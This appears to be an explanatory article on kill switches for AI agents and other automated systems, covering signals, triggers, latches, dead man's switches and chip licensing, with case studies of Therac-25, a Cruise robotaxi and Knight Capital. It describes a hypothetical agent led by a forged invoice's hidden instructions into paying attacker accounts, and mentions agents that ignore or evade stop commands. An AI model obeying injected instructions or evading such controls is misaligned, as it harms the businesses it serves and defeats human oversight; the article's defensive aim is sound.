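# Software kill switches for AI: how a programmed rule stops a system, who decides, and how it halts without damage

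## The parts of a software kill switch

A software kill switch is a programmed rule, with the means to carry it out, that halts a system when a measured signal crosses a limit or an authorised person orders a stop. Exchanges, factories and phone makers use versions of it. Interest in kill switches for AI has grown with the spread of AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a browser, a database or a bank account, so that what the model writes turns into actions. A factual error that would only mislead a chatbot's reader may cause an agent to pay the wrong supplier repeatedly overnight.

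Suppose a wholesale company lets an agent work through its accounts after hours. The agent reads suppliers' invoices, matches each one to an order and pays it. On a normal night it makes about forty payments an hour, nearly all to bank accounts it has paid before. At 2.10 one morning it starts changing suppliers' bank details and paying the new accounts. A monitoring program gives the agent's activity an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from normal. Within a few minutes the score climbs from 0.2 to 0.93, passing the company's limit of 0.9. This triggers a rule that shuts off the payment tool and revokes the agent's credential for the bank, the digital key that lets it use the account. The rule also returns eleven half-processed invoices to the queue and phones the accountant on duty, who looks at the payments and keeps the agent stopped. By morning the engineers have found a forged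 invoice with instructions to the agent hidden in its text. They remove it, fix the weakness that let it in and test the rule again, and the finance director approves the restart at eleven.

### From signal to restart

The *signal* is whatever the switch measures, in this case the number of payments and where they go. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other events after which an agent should lose access, including a leaked credential, an abnormal pattern of tool calls, hidden instructions in the material the agent reads, and a change of the underlying model. A program can check for some of these directly. Other problems become apparent only over several steps, each of which seems sensible alone. The legal scholar Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SafetyDrift* (2026), whose monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps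 before they happened.

The *trigger* is the condition that makes the switch act, here a score at or above the threshold of 0.9. Every threshold has a drawback. At 0.6, the company might get a false alarm (a stop when nothing is wrong) at the end of each quarter, when payments bunch up. At 0.99, the forger would have had more time before the switch acted.

The next part is the *decision*, which can be automatic, human or both. In the accounts case, the rule stopped the agent first and a person reviewed the stop afterwards, which suits fast systems because money can move before a person responds. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, reverses this order in critical situations by having a human expert approve or override the AI component's decisions before they are carried out. Human override is a person's power to order or cancel a stop against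 the automatic rule's decision, which the accountant had but chose not to use.

The *halting action* is what the switch then does to the system, such as shutting off one tool or revoking one key. It should bring the system to a *safe state*, in which it does no further harm. For the accounts agent, that means no money leaving and every unpaid invoice back in the queue, with its records intact. Switching off is one way to reach a safe state. CSIRO also describes a fallback that returns the system to its state before the AI component's decision, which can undo a database entry but not a bank transfer that has already gone out.

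The last part, the *restart rule*, sets out who may restart the system and which checks must come first. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found none that fully explained when operation may resume. The American standards institute NIST and two security agencies partly filled this gap on 16 October 2026, when they published voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to the summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators should rebuild from verified copies, confirm that monitors, logs, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work, and check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. They should also record the risk they accept in restarting. The wholesale company could replay its incident by feeding the forged invoice to a test copy of the agent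 that isn't connected to a real bank account.

### The rule in pseudocode

The company's rule fits in a dozen lines:

```
stopped = no

every second, and before each payment:
    if stopped = no and (score >= 0.9 or manual_stop = on):
        stopped = yes
        revoke the agent's bank credential
        alert the person on duty
    if stopped = yes:
        refuse all payments

when an authorised person asks for a reset:
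    if manual_stop = off and restart_checks = passed:
        stopped = no
        issue a new bank credential
```

The variable `stopped` is a latch. Once it is set to "yes", the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it. A halted agent does nothing unusual, so its anomaly score soon drops back towards zero. Without the latch, a rule based only on the score would then reopen the payment tool. The agent would pick up the same forged invoice and the score would climb again, with a few more payments lost in each round. The reset does not depend on the score falling, because a low score after a stop shows little more than that the agent has stopped.

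The check has to run before each payment as well as every second, because a program can send many payments within a second. The first line has a bug. If the computer that runs the rule reboots, `stopped` goes back to "no", which releases the latch. A sound version would keep the value on disk and start from "yes" if it could not read it.

A programmed rule can act with no person present, unlike a physical button. It can also stop some actions and allow others, for instance by blocking payments while the system continues to read invoices. However, it depends on working software, while a button wired into the power supply does not.

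### How much to stop

Between leaving an agent alone and ending it lies a range of halting actions. (Machinery standards have their own stop categories, which turn on how and when the power goes.) In the accounts case the range runs roughly like this:

| Halting action | Effect on the accounts agent | What can still go on |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | At most five payments an hour | The same harm, more slowly |
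| Block new requests | No new invoices come in | Work on invoices already in hand |
| Disable one tool | No payments; reading and matching continue | Damage through other tools, such as edits to suppliers' bank details |
| Revoke credentials | The bank rejects the agent's key | Orders the bank has already accepted; any other valid key |
| Pause | The agent freezes in mid-task, memory intact | Jobs it has handed to other programs |
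| Terminate | The process ends, and unsaved work may go with it | The same jobs, and any other copy of the agent |

Perez divides such measures into hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations, and soft stops, which collapse its permissions or its access to tools. The trade publication TechTarget recommends matching the action to the fault, with a slowdown or local shutdown for a slight drift in the data or an unplanned bill, and the global stop kept in reserve. That is sensible, but operators need to know more about a fault to use a narrow stop than a broad one. If the wholesale company had disabled only the payment tool, its agent could have kept altering bank details, and a clerk might have paid the altered accounts by hand the next day. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, also warns that operators who fail to grasp an incident's scope may suspend far more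 of the system than they need to.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) distinguishes revoking an agent's credential, which ends its active session, from removing its identity altogether. After revocation, the agent can stay registered and other systems may still trust it, so a compromised identity can become active again later. For a forged invoice, a new key is probably enough, but if someone had stolen the agent's identity, the company would need to delete that identity.

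### The model and the program around it

A model only produces text, so it cannot pay anyone by itself. When it writes something like "pay this invoice", a separate program with access to the bank sends the order. Perez bases much of his account of stopping on this division. Output in which a model resists its own shutdown has no effect until a program executes it. That program is conventional software, so an operator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model writes.

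This means nobody has to persuade the model or understand it in order to stop it. But the argument holds only while the agent has no access to the controls, as Perez requires. An agent that can edit the program's settings or create new credentials for itself has some control over the software that is supposed to halt it. "The program" is also usually several programs, often under different owners: one that drives the model, others that connect it to tools, and the outside services those tools use. The wholesale company can stop its own software at once, but it has to ask the bank to stop the bank's.

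### What outlives the process

Ending the agent's process is the most obvious way to halt it, but it is weak on its own. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider before it is stopped. The operator then cancels the task and gets a confirmation, revokes the agent's credential, and sees the process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a worker program on another machine picks it up and turns the reservation into a real transaction. In the accounts case, this would be a payment that the agent scheduled at 2.05 for six in the morning, which the bank would still make even though the agent ended at 2.15.

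Each of the operator's three observations was true. A confirmed cancellation shows only that some endpoint accepted or attempted the request. A revoked credential no longer grants access, but it may already have been used to create other credentials or to authorise a job that never checks it again. A process exit shows only that one process has ended. Copies and helpers add to the difficulty. An agent may start sub-agents, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) relays the observation that each may have to be stopped separately unless revocation also cancels every credential descended from the original one. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a similar worry from a workshop of more than 400 participants, that isolating a single machine seemed insufficient against an agent with many connected services.

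Zhu and Wang propose retiring the agent's authority at its source, then putting a fence at every place where an action could still take effect, so that the bank itself refuses anything that traces back to the retired authority. The same programs continue any work they do under someone else's valid authority. The protocol reports one of three results, which are stopped, not stopped, or undetermined. A timeout never counts as a stop, and if a provider offers no way to check, the result is undetermined. In their tests, two runs with cancellation alone and one with retirement at the source alone let a late action through, while two runs with the fence added refused it. These were a few scripted runs without a real provider. They show that a late action can get through and that a fence can block it, but not how often this would happen in a real shutdown.

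A related fault appears in the software that companies use to build agents. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks, including LangGraph, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, using small scripted programs without an AI model. One test starts a tool, cancels the run while the tool is working, and checks whether the tool's action still happens after the cancellation has come through. In each framework, the action still happened in at least one configuration. The result depended partly on how a programmer had written the tool, which an operator cannot tell from the stop button. In three of the Python frameworks, one style of code cancelled cleanly, while the same job on a separate thread ran to its end.

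Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate refuses any action from a cancelled run and adds about a millisecond to each write. Khan is an independent researcher who distributes such a gate, so his case for it deserves some caution. The fault he reports is easier to accept because anyone can rerun the test programs. He states that his guarantee holds only if every route to the outside world goes through the gate.

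### Stopping from outside, and stopping on silence

If the code that stops an agent runs inside the agent's own program, it freezes when the program freezes, and an agent with permission to change the program can also change the stopping code. These are sufficient reasons to keep the switch separate. TechTarget also claims, without offering evidence, that any agent able to ignore a stop command will do so. Under the American practices, agents should have no access to the processes and logs that monitor them, according to National Law Review. Chip makers have also begun to sell this separation. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes NVIDIA Sentry, a hardware design for monitoring agents from a protected domain apart from the machine they run on. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds.

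Distance creates a new weakness, since the connection can fail. In the pseudocode above, a monitor that crashes at two in the morning leaves its last score standing at a harmless 0.2, and the rule sees nothing wrong for the rest of the night. The old answer to this is the dead man's switch. A train driver holds down a pedal or handle, and when the pressure stops, the brakes come on. The software version waits for a regular "still safe" signal and halts the system when the signal fails to arrive. In the company's rule it takes one more condition beside the threshold and the manual stop:

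```
or the last "still safe" signal is more than 10 seconds old
```

Both ends of the connection can follow this logic. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. TechTarget suggests that an agent switch to a locked or limited mode when it loses contact with its controller. Zhu and Wang mention another method, keys that expire quickly unless the controller keeps renewing them. Once renewals stop and the key expires, the bank refuses the agent's requests without anyone having to receive a stop command, although an order the bank has already accepted may still go through.

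A dead man's switch works only if its signal is reliable. In 2003 a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Railways responded with vigilance devices, which sound a warning and require the driver to release and press the pedal again. Software can fail the same way if a simple timer keeps sending "still safe" after the monitor has hung. To prevent this, the accounts agent's switch should receive the signal only after the monitor has scored a fresh batch of payments. The company must also decide how long the signal can be missing before the switch stops the agent. A ten-second limit lets the agent make payments unsupervised for up to ten seconds, but with a one-second limit, any brief network fault will stop a working agent and wake the accountant.

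## Hardware cut-off and programmed stop compared: Therac-25, a Cruise robotaxi and AI chips

The dead man's timer on the accounts agent is itself a program, so a software fault could disable it. A hardware cut-off stops a system by removing its power or a physical connection, so it works whatever the system's software does. But removing power sometimes makes matters worse. Factory engineers have had to choose between these two kinds of stop for decades, and their standards have names for the options.

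### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's actuators (the motors and other parts that make it move). Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, calls this an uncontrolled stop. Category 1 is a controlled stop, in which the power stays on while the control system slows the machine down and goes off once the machine has stopped. Category 2 is also a controlled stop, but the power stays on afterwards.

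Cutting the power isn't always the quickest or safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade that loses power keeps spinning until friction stops it, but its motor could brake it sooner. The engineering blog post *Stop Categories* describes a vertical axis that may collapse without power, so the machine needs a mechanical brake to keep its tooling from falling. Other devices need power to stay safe, and for these the post suggests a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, at least for ordinary stops.

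ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows categories 0 and 1 but not 2. After a category 2 stop, the machine stays still only because its control system holds it in place. If that system fails or receives a command, the machine can move again, perhaps while a rescuer has an arm inside it. A category 1 stop relies on the control system for the few seconds the machine takes to slow down, and then the power is cut.

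The stop categories have rough equivalents for the wholesale company's accounts agent. Cutting power to its server is like a category 0 stop. Returning the half-processed invoices to the queue and then ending the process is closer to category 1. Pausing the agent with its memory and bank credential intact resembles category 2, which a machinery engineer would not accept in an emergency.

The categories describe how a machine stops, while an emergency stop is a function that a person starts with a single action. According to Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, the standards treat an emergency stop as a complementary measure because it does not keep anyone away from the hazard. It also works only if somebody activates it. Perez describes a February 2026 accident in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than twenty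 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat cancer, using electrons for tissue near the surface and X-rays for deeper tissue. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and the files of American and Canadian regulators.

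The earlier Therac-20 came from a design that could run without a computer. It had independent circuits to monitor the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks. An interlock blocks an action unless a condition is met, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open. AECL designed the Therac-25 around computer control and decided not to duplicate all of this hardware, so software took over many of the checks. One programmer had written that software over several years, using routines from older models. AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 excluded remaining programming errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in a hundred billion, and gave no justification for the number.

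One of the software checks concerned the turntable, which moved different equipment into the beam's path for each type of treatment. It also had a "field-light" position, which the operator used to line up the machine with the patient's body. The beam should never come on in that position, because the equipment that spreads it or converts it into X-rays is out of the way. On 17 January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, it came on all the same. In simplified form, the faulty code worked like this:

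```
on each pass through the set-up routine:
    Class3 = Class3 + 1        (one byte, so 255 + 1 gives 0)

interlock check:
    if Class3 is not 0:
        measure the turntable's position
        if the position is wrong: block the beam
    if Class3 is 0:
        skip the check
```

While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran its set-up routine several hundred times and added 1 to the variable `Class3` on each pass. Any value except zero meant that the turntable still needed checking. But the variable was stored in one byte, which cannot hold a number above 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. When it did, the program skipped the turntable check and did not block the beam. The operator happened to give the "set" command at one of these moments, with the turntable still in the field-light position, and the software turned on the beam at full energy.

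The console showed no dose. After five or six seconds the machine paused, and the operator pressed a key to proceed, which probably gave the patient a second overdose. The prescription was for 86 rads (an older unit of absorbed radiation), but the patient could have received 8,000 to 10,000. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications of the overdose. Investigators could not reproduce the fault on the machine, and AECL found it only after examining the code. The simple fix was to set `Class3` to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

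Two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986 had a different cause. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, part of the program did not register the correction. The machine then combined settings for two different treatments. Simulations suggest that the first Tyler patient received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, instead of the prescribed 180.

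The machine in Tyler stopped itself, but the beam stayed on for about 0.3 seconds first. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the console showed an underdose. The stop was only a "treatment pause" with no latch, so the operator could end it with one key. The staff were used to carrying on after frequent harmless pauses, so she pressed the key, and the beam came on again while the patient was trying to get up from the table.

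The Therac-20 contained the same editing fault that killed patients on the Therac-25, but nobody received an overdose because its independent circuits kept the beam from turning on. The Therac-25 relied on software for that protection. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students began using it. The students made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways, and some of those corrections set off the fault.

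AECL's first repair plan included a circuit that would shut off the beam independently of the software and that only administrative staff could reset. After the Yakima overdose of 1987, the US regulator, the FDA, concluded that software alone could not make the machine safe and also required a hardware interlock on the turntable. AECL turned many pauses into suspensions, which an operator could not clear with the proceed key. These changes added an independent cut-off and a latch, both of which the machine had lacked.

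Leveson and Turner advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control, and to treat all the software as a single component whose failure alone must not cause an accident. They do not claim that hardware is infallible or that software was the only cause. AECL blamed a 1985 overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty microswitch, although its engineers could not reproduce the failure. The company replaced the switch arrangement and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Partly because of that claim, staff in Yakima ruled out the machine as the cause when an earlier patient there developed burns.

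A physical button doesn't guarantee a hardware cut-off. Leveson, in *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A red button may only send a message to a program, in which case it does nothing if the program has frozen. An engineer has to trace the button's wiring to find out which kind of stop it provides.

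### A robotaxi that stopped and then moved

Therac-25's software failed to keep a dangerous beam off. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless Cruise car stopped after a collision, then moved again because it was programmed to pull over.

The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which had nobody on board. Cruise later commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put their timelines together:

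| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; its software classifies this as a side impact |
| 0.23 | A front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian trapped underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| 5.8 | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the car |
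| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which the company submitted to the federal road-safety regulator, describes the rule that made the car move again. After a collision, the software selected a response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software had the wrong location for the woman, the point of impact and the car itself.

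Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The halt and the pull-over both worked as Cruise's engineers had intended, but the choice of safe state was wrong. The industry calls such a state a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term is misleading, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal. Perez notes that the EU's AI Act similarly requires that high-risk systems can halt "in a safe state" but doesn't specify what counts as one.

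Pulling over is a sensible rule for many collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane at night may cause another crash. San Francisco officials had also already complained that Cruise's cars got in the way of emergency crews. But the rule is safe only if the software knows where the people are. This car had tracked a pedestrian nearby, hit something and lost track of her. Koopman regards that as reason enough to require at least approval from Cruise's remote assistance centre before the car moved again. The car waited a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over by the time the remote staff had a picture.

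Under Koopman's proposal, a car that stopped after a collision would stay stopped until a person released it. Cars would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump until somebody had looked at the video, but that seems acceptable for any collision that might involve a pedestrian. A hardware cut-off that removed drive power after every collision would also have kept this car still, but it could leave another car stranded on a tram line.

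A much simpler rule eventually ended the dragging by slowing the car to a stop when its wheels slipped. Without that rule, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. The rule worked even though the software never detected that anyone was underneath, because it did not depend on identifying the accident correctly. AECL's added circuit likewise reacted to a high pulse without having to determine which treatment the operator had chosen. A last-resort trigger should probably rely on a measurement that stays informative even when the rest of the system has misinterpreted the situation.

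Computer control did not make the first stop especially quick either. According to Exponent's analysis, the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The brake command came about half a second after she entered the lane.

Stopping one car left the rest of the fleet running the same software. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. The Quinn Emanuel report, filed by Cruise (2024) with the state's utilities commission, found that staff played, or tried to play, a video of the accident to officials on 3 October but did not point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise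 and General Motors and did not interview the regulators, so its account relies mostly on the company's side. Even by that account, the officials who could stop the fleet depended on Cruise to tell them the most important fact about the crash.

Cruise responded with another software update, which it said would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. The company estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

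### Cutting the power to AI

AI models run on specialised chips in data centres. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls direct physical control of data centres the most straightforward way to govern them. Opening the right circuit breakers cuts power to the chips and stops them.

Finding the right breakers is difficult. Data centres have batteries and generators to survive a power failure, so cutting the grid supply may not stop anything for hours. The operator has to disconnect the machines downstream of the backup power, which also stops every other customer's work on those machines and may destroy unsaved data. Powerful AI systems are also spread over many machines, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says, "There's no single plug to pull." Someone can also copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model,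 to another site, and a power cut at the first site wouldn't affect that copy.

Most users don't own the building where their model runs. If the wholesale company rents its model from a provider, cutting the power in its office stops the company's own programs, but the model keeps serving other customers.

Cloud providers already use a less drastic control when they suspend a customer's account, limit its share of the chips or refuse to run a particular model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts this among the controls in use today and notes that its main limit is jurisdiction. A customer can move to a provider in a country with looser rules, and the control doesn't affect an organisation with its own chips. Although people discuss it alongside hardware controls, suspending an account is a programmed stop because the provider's software blocks access.

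### Chips that need permission to run

A regulator may not know where a chip is. Someone may have stolen or smuggled it, or installed it in a shielded room without an internet connection. Petrie observes that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach such a chip. The alternative is a dead man's switch inside the chip that stops it unless it receives a signal permitting it to run.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would need a valid "operating license". The same year, researchers from universities and companies, including OpenAI, suggested adding a small co-processor to AI chips to hold a digital certificate. According to HotHardware's *Scientists Propose An AI Kill Switch In Case Things Go Disastrously Wrong*, a regulator might have to renew this certificate periodically and could withdraw it to prevent misuse.

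Petrie gives a more detailed design. Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks, and each of them would separately go through the same procedure:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authoriser signs that number with a secret key and sends back the signature as a licence.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is built into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
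4. Every operation the block performs takes one off the allowance. At zero, it stops doing its part of the chip's work.

The public key can verify a signature but cannot produce one, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret to steal. The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie puts the chance that a block will repeat a number that already has a licence at about 10⁻²⁵.

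Suppose, for illustration, that a licence adds 4.8 million operations and a block performs 100,000 an hour, so each licence lasts for 48 hours of work. If the authoriser decides to halt the chip six hours after issuing a licence, the chip can keep working for another 42 hours. Shorter licences would reduce this delay but cause more needless stops, as with the time limit on the accounts agent's signal. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to leave time to restore a broken connection. His off-switch is therefore slower than a circuit breaker, and far too slow to stop an agent in the middle of a bank transfer. It is suited to denying someone large numbers of chips over weeks or months.

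The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip powers up, so a chip that has lost power cannot resume work until the authoriser issues new licences. Without this feature, a power cut would stop the chip only until power returned. The feature would also make it harder for an honest operator to restart after an ordinary blackout.

Petrie uses so many blocks because an attacker then has to defeat most of them without damaging the working circuits beside them. On the Therac-25, by contrast, a single byte was enough to bypass the check. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

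He also recommends mixing different designs, so that one mathematical breakthrough would not unlock every block. One design uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After about a hundred licences, an eavesdropper could know at most half of the bits and would still have to guess around 25 of the next 50. With a one-second delay after each guess, trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) combinations would take roughly a year.

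None of this gives today's AI chips a working off-switch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement built into the hardware as largely theoretical. Axios reports that versions of the technology behind the think tank's proposal already exist, but that they would need hardening against sophisticated attackers and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate. Petrie had earlier proposed a quicker version in firmware, the low-level software on a chip, using security hardware that chips already have. He concedes that someone with physical access might defeat it by attacking a single point. The more robust design would take years to manufacture and longer to replace older chips, which would keep working without needing permission.

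### Who else could use the switch

Whoever controls a chip's off-switch can also turn off chips that are causing no harm. HotHardware warns that such a switch would attract hackers and that repressive governments could use it to shut down projects they dislike. In August 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said publicly that its chips do not have kill switches and should not, because attackers could exploit them as single points of failure. Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, might use the off-switch against other AI systems. The paper leaves how to prevent this to further research.

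Petrie accepts that the infrastructure around the chips needs as much protection as the chips themselves. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently, so Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences, so Petrie also proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the effect of any one theft.

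This is a reasonable answer to theft, at least in theory, but it deals less well with a government that abuses its position. The chips are off by default, so an authoriser who wants to stop somebody's chips only has to withhold the next licence. Joint signing helps only if the parties are independent, and requiring more signatures makes theft harder but unfair refusal easier. Suppose that five parties hold keys and any three can issue a licence. A thief has to rob three of them, and three have to refuse before the chips stop. If all five must sign, a thief has to rob all five, but any one party can stop the chips by refusing. Petrie's paper doesn't cover who should authorise licences, or on what grounds.

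Nvidia's objection also applies more to the authoriser than to the chip. The chip has thousands of separate blocks, so an attack on any single point would not succeed, but the same few keys control all of them. Even without an attacker, a design flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work. Petrie expects that chip makers could limit this risk with the methods they use for other components.

### The two stops side by side

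The software company MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that, Axios reports, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account. MuleSoft claims the switch works even on an agent that tries to evade it. A circuit breaker can't stop one request and leave the others running, but an attacker who gets into the company's network can't reprogram it. Programmable safety controllers lack that protection, and attackers have already targeted them in an industrial plant.

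The table compares a device that removes power from outside the system with a rule that runs on a computer. Permission-based chips fall between the two because circuits enforce the stop, but people and software decide whether to renew the licence.

| | Hardware cut-off | Programmed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Removes power almost at once when someone or something triggers it, though moving parts may coast; a chip licence may take days to run out | Can act within milliseconds, but only if the program is running and its signal is right |
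| Selectivity | Low: everything on the circuit stops | High: can block one tool, user or task and leave the rest running |
| Dependence on software | None, if the device is wired directly to the power; a button that only sends a message to a program is a programmed stop | Complete: one wrong value can skip the check, as on the Therac-25 |
| Exposure to remote attack | Very low for a local switch with no network connection; higher for licensed chips, whose signing keys an attacker may steal or delete | Higher, because anyone who gains control of the program or its credentials may disable or misuse the stop |
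| Effect on data | May lose unsaved work and leave files half written | Can save work and finish or undo open transactions first, if there is time |
| Ease of restart | Slower: someone has to restore the power and check the system; licensed chips also need new licences | Easy, and without a latch too easy: one key on the Therac-25, a twentieth of a second in the Cruise car |

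## Stopping trading algorithms: Knight Capital, Citigroup and market-wide halts

A programmed stop is useful only if it is connected to the system it is meant to stop. On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital had limits and monitors, but none of them could halt the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. For about 45 minutes that morning, the program made trades nobody intended, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

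### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its order router took in "parent" orders from other parts of the firm and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the router, called Power Peg, kept sending child orders until it had traded the full amount of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted the traded shares to an earlier point in the router's code, and they didn't retest Power Peg afterwards. In simplified form, the change did this:

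```
before 2005:
    while shares_traded < shares_ordered:
        send a child order
        add the shares it trades to shares_traded

after 2005:
    while shares_traded < shares_ordered:
        send a child order
        (shares_traded no longer changes)
```

The loop now had no end, which did no harm as long as nothing switched it on.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, or setting, that had switched Power Peg on. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

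The exchange's programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to the router. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 parent orders.

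Between about 8.01 that morning and the market opening at 9.30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, the technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still held the old code, so new orders triggered Power Peg there too. Restoring the previous version is a normal response to a bad software release, but here the previous version contained the fault. If the team had disconnected the router first, the same mistake would have sent no orders to the market.

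Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks, and in another 74 it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned. Other investors were also affected, because in 37 stocks the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume.

### What was missing

Knight had a usable signal besides the emails. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring program measured positions only after the trades had gone through. It raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever watched it had to remember them. Its figures also lagged when trading was heavy.

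Knight also lacked a trigger. The SEC suggests that it could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If customers have asked for 10,000 shares and the router has already bought 10,000, it should not buy more. Like the wheel-slip rule that finally stopped the Cruise car, this check works without diagnosing the fault.

Knight also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. The firm evidently knew how to build an automatic stop, because one of its trading groups had one that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit, but it had not put one on the router. Even a prompt stop would have left Knight holding the shares it had already bought, so a safe halt would also have required a plan for selling them.

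### Could a person have reacted in time?

A common argument for automatic stops is that harm can build up faster than people can react, and Knight's figures partly support it. Knight made four million trades in 45 minutes, or almost 1,500 a second, so a supervisor who took one minute to notice the problem and press a button would have let through nearly 90,000. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, although it probably did not build up evenly.

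If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes instead of 45, Knight would have avoided most of those trades. Its staff were slow because they tried to understand the fault before stopping the system, and nobody had told them to stop it first. An automatic limit could have restricted trading in the first minute, and people with the authority to shut the system down could have stopped it after that.

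### Limits and kill functionality in law

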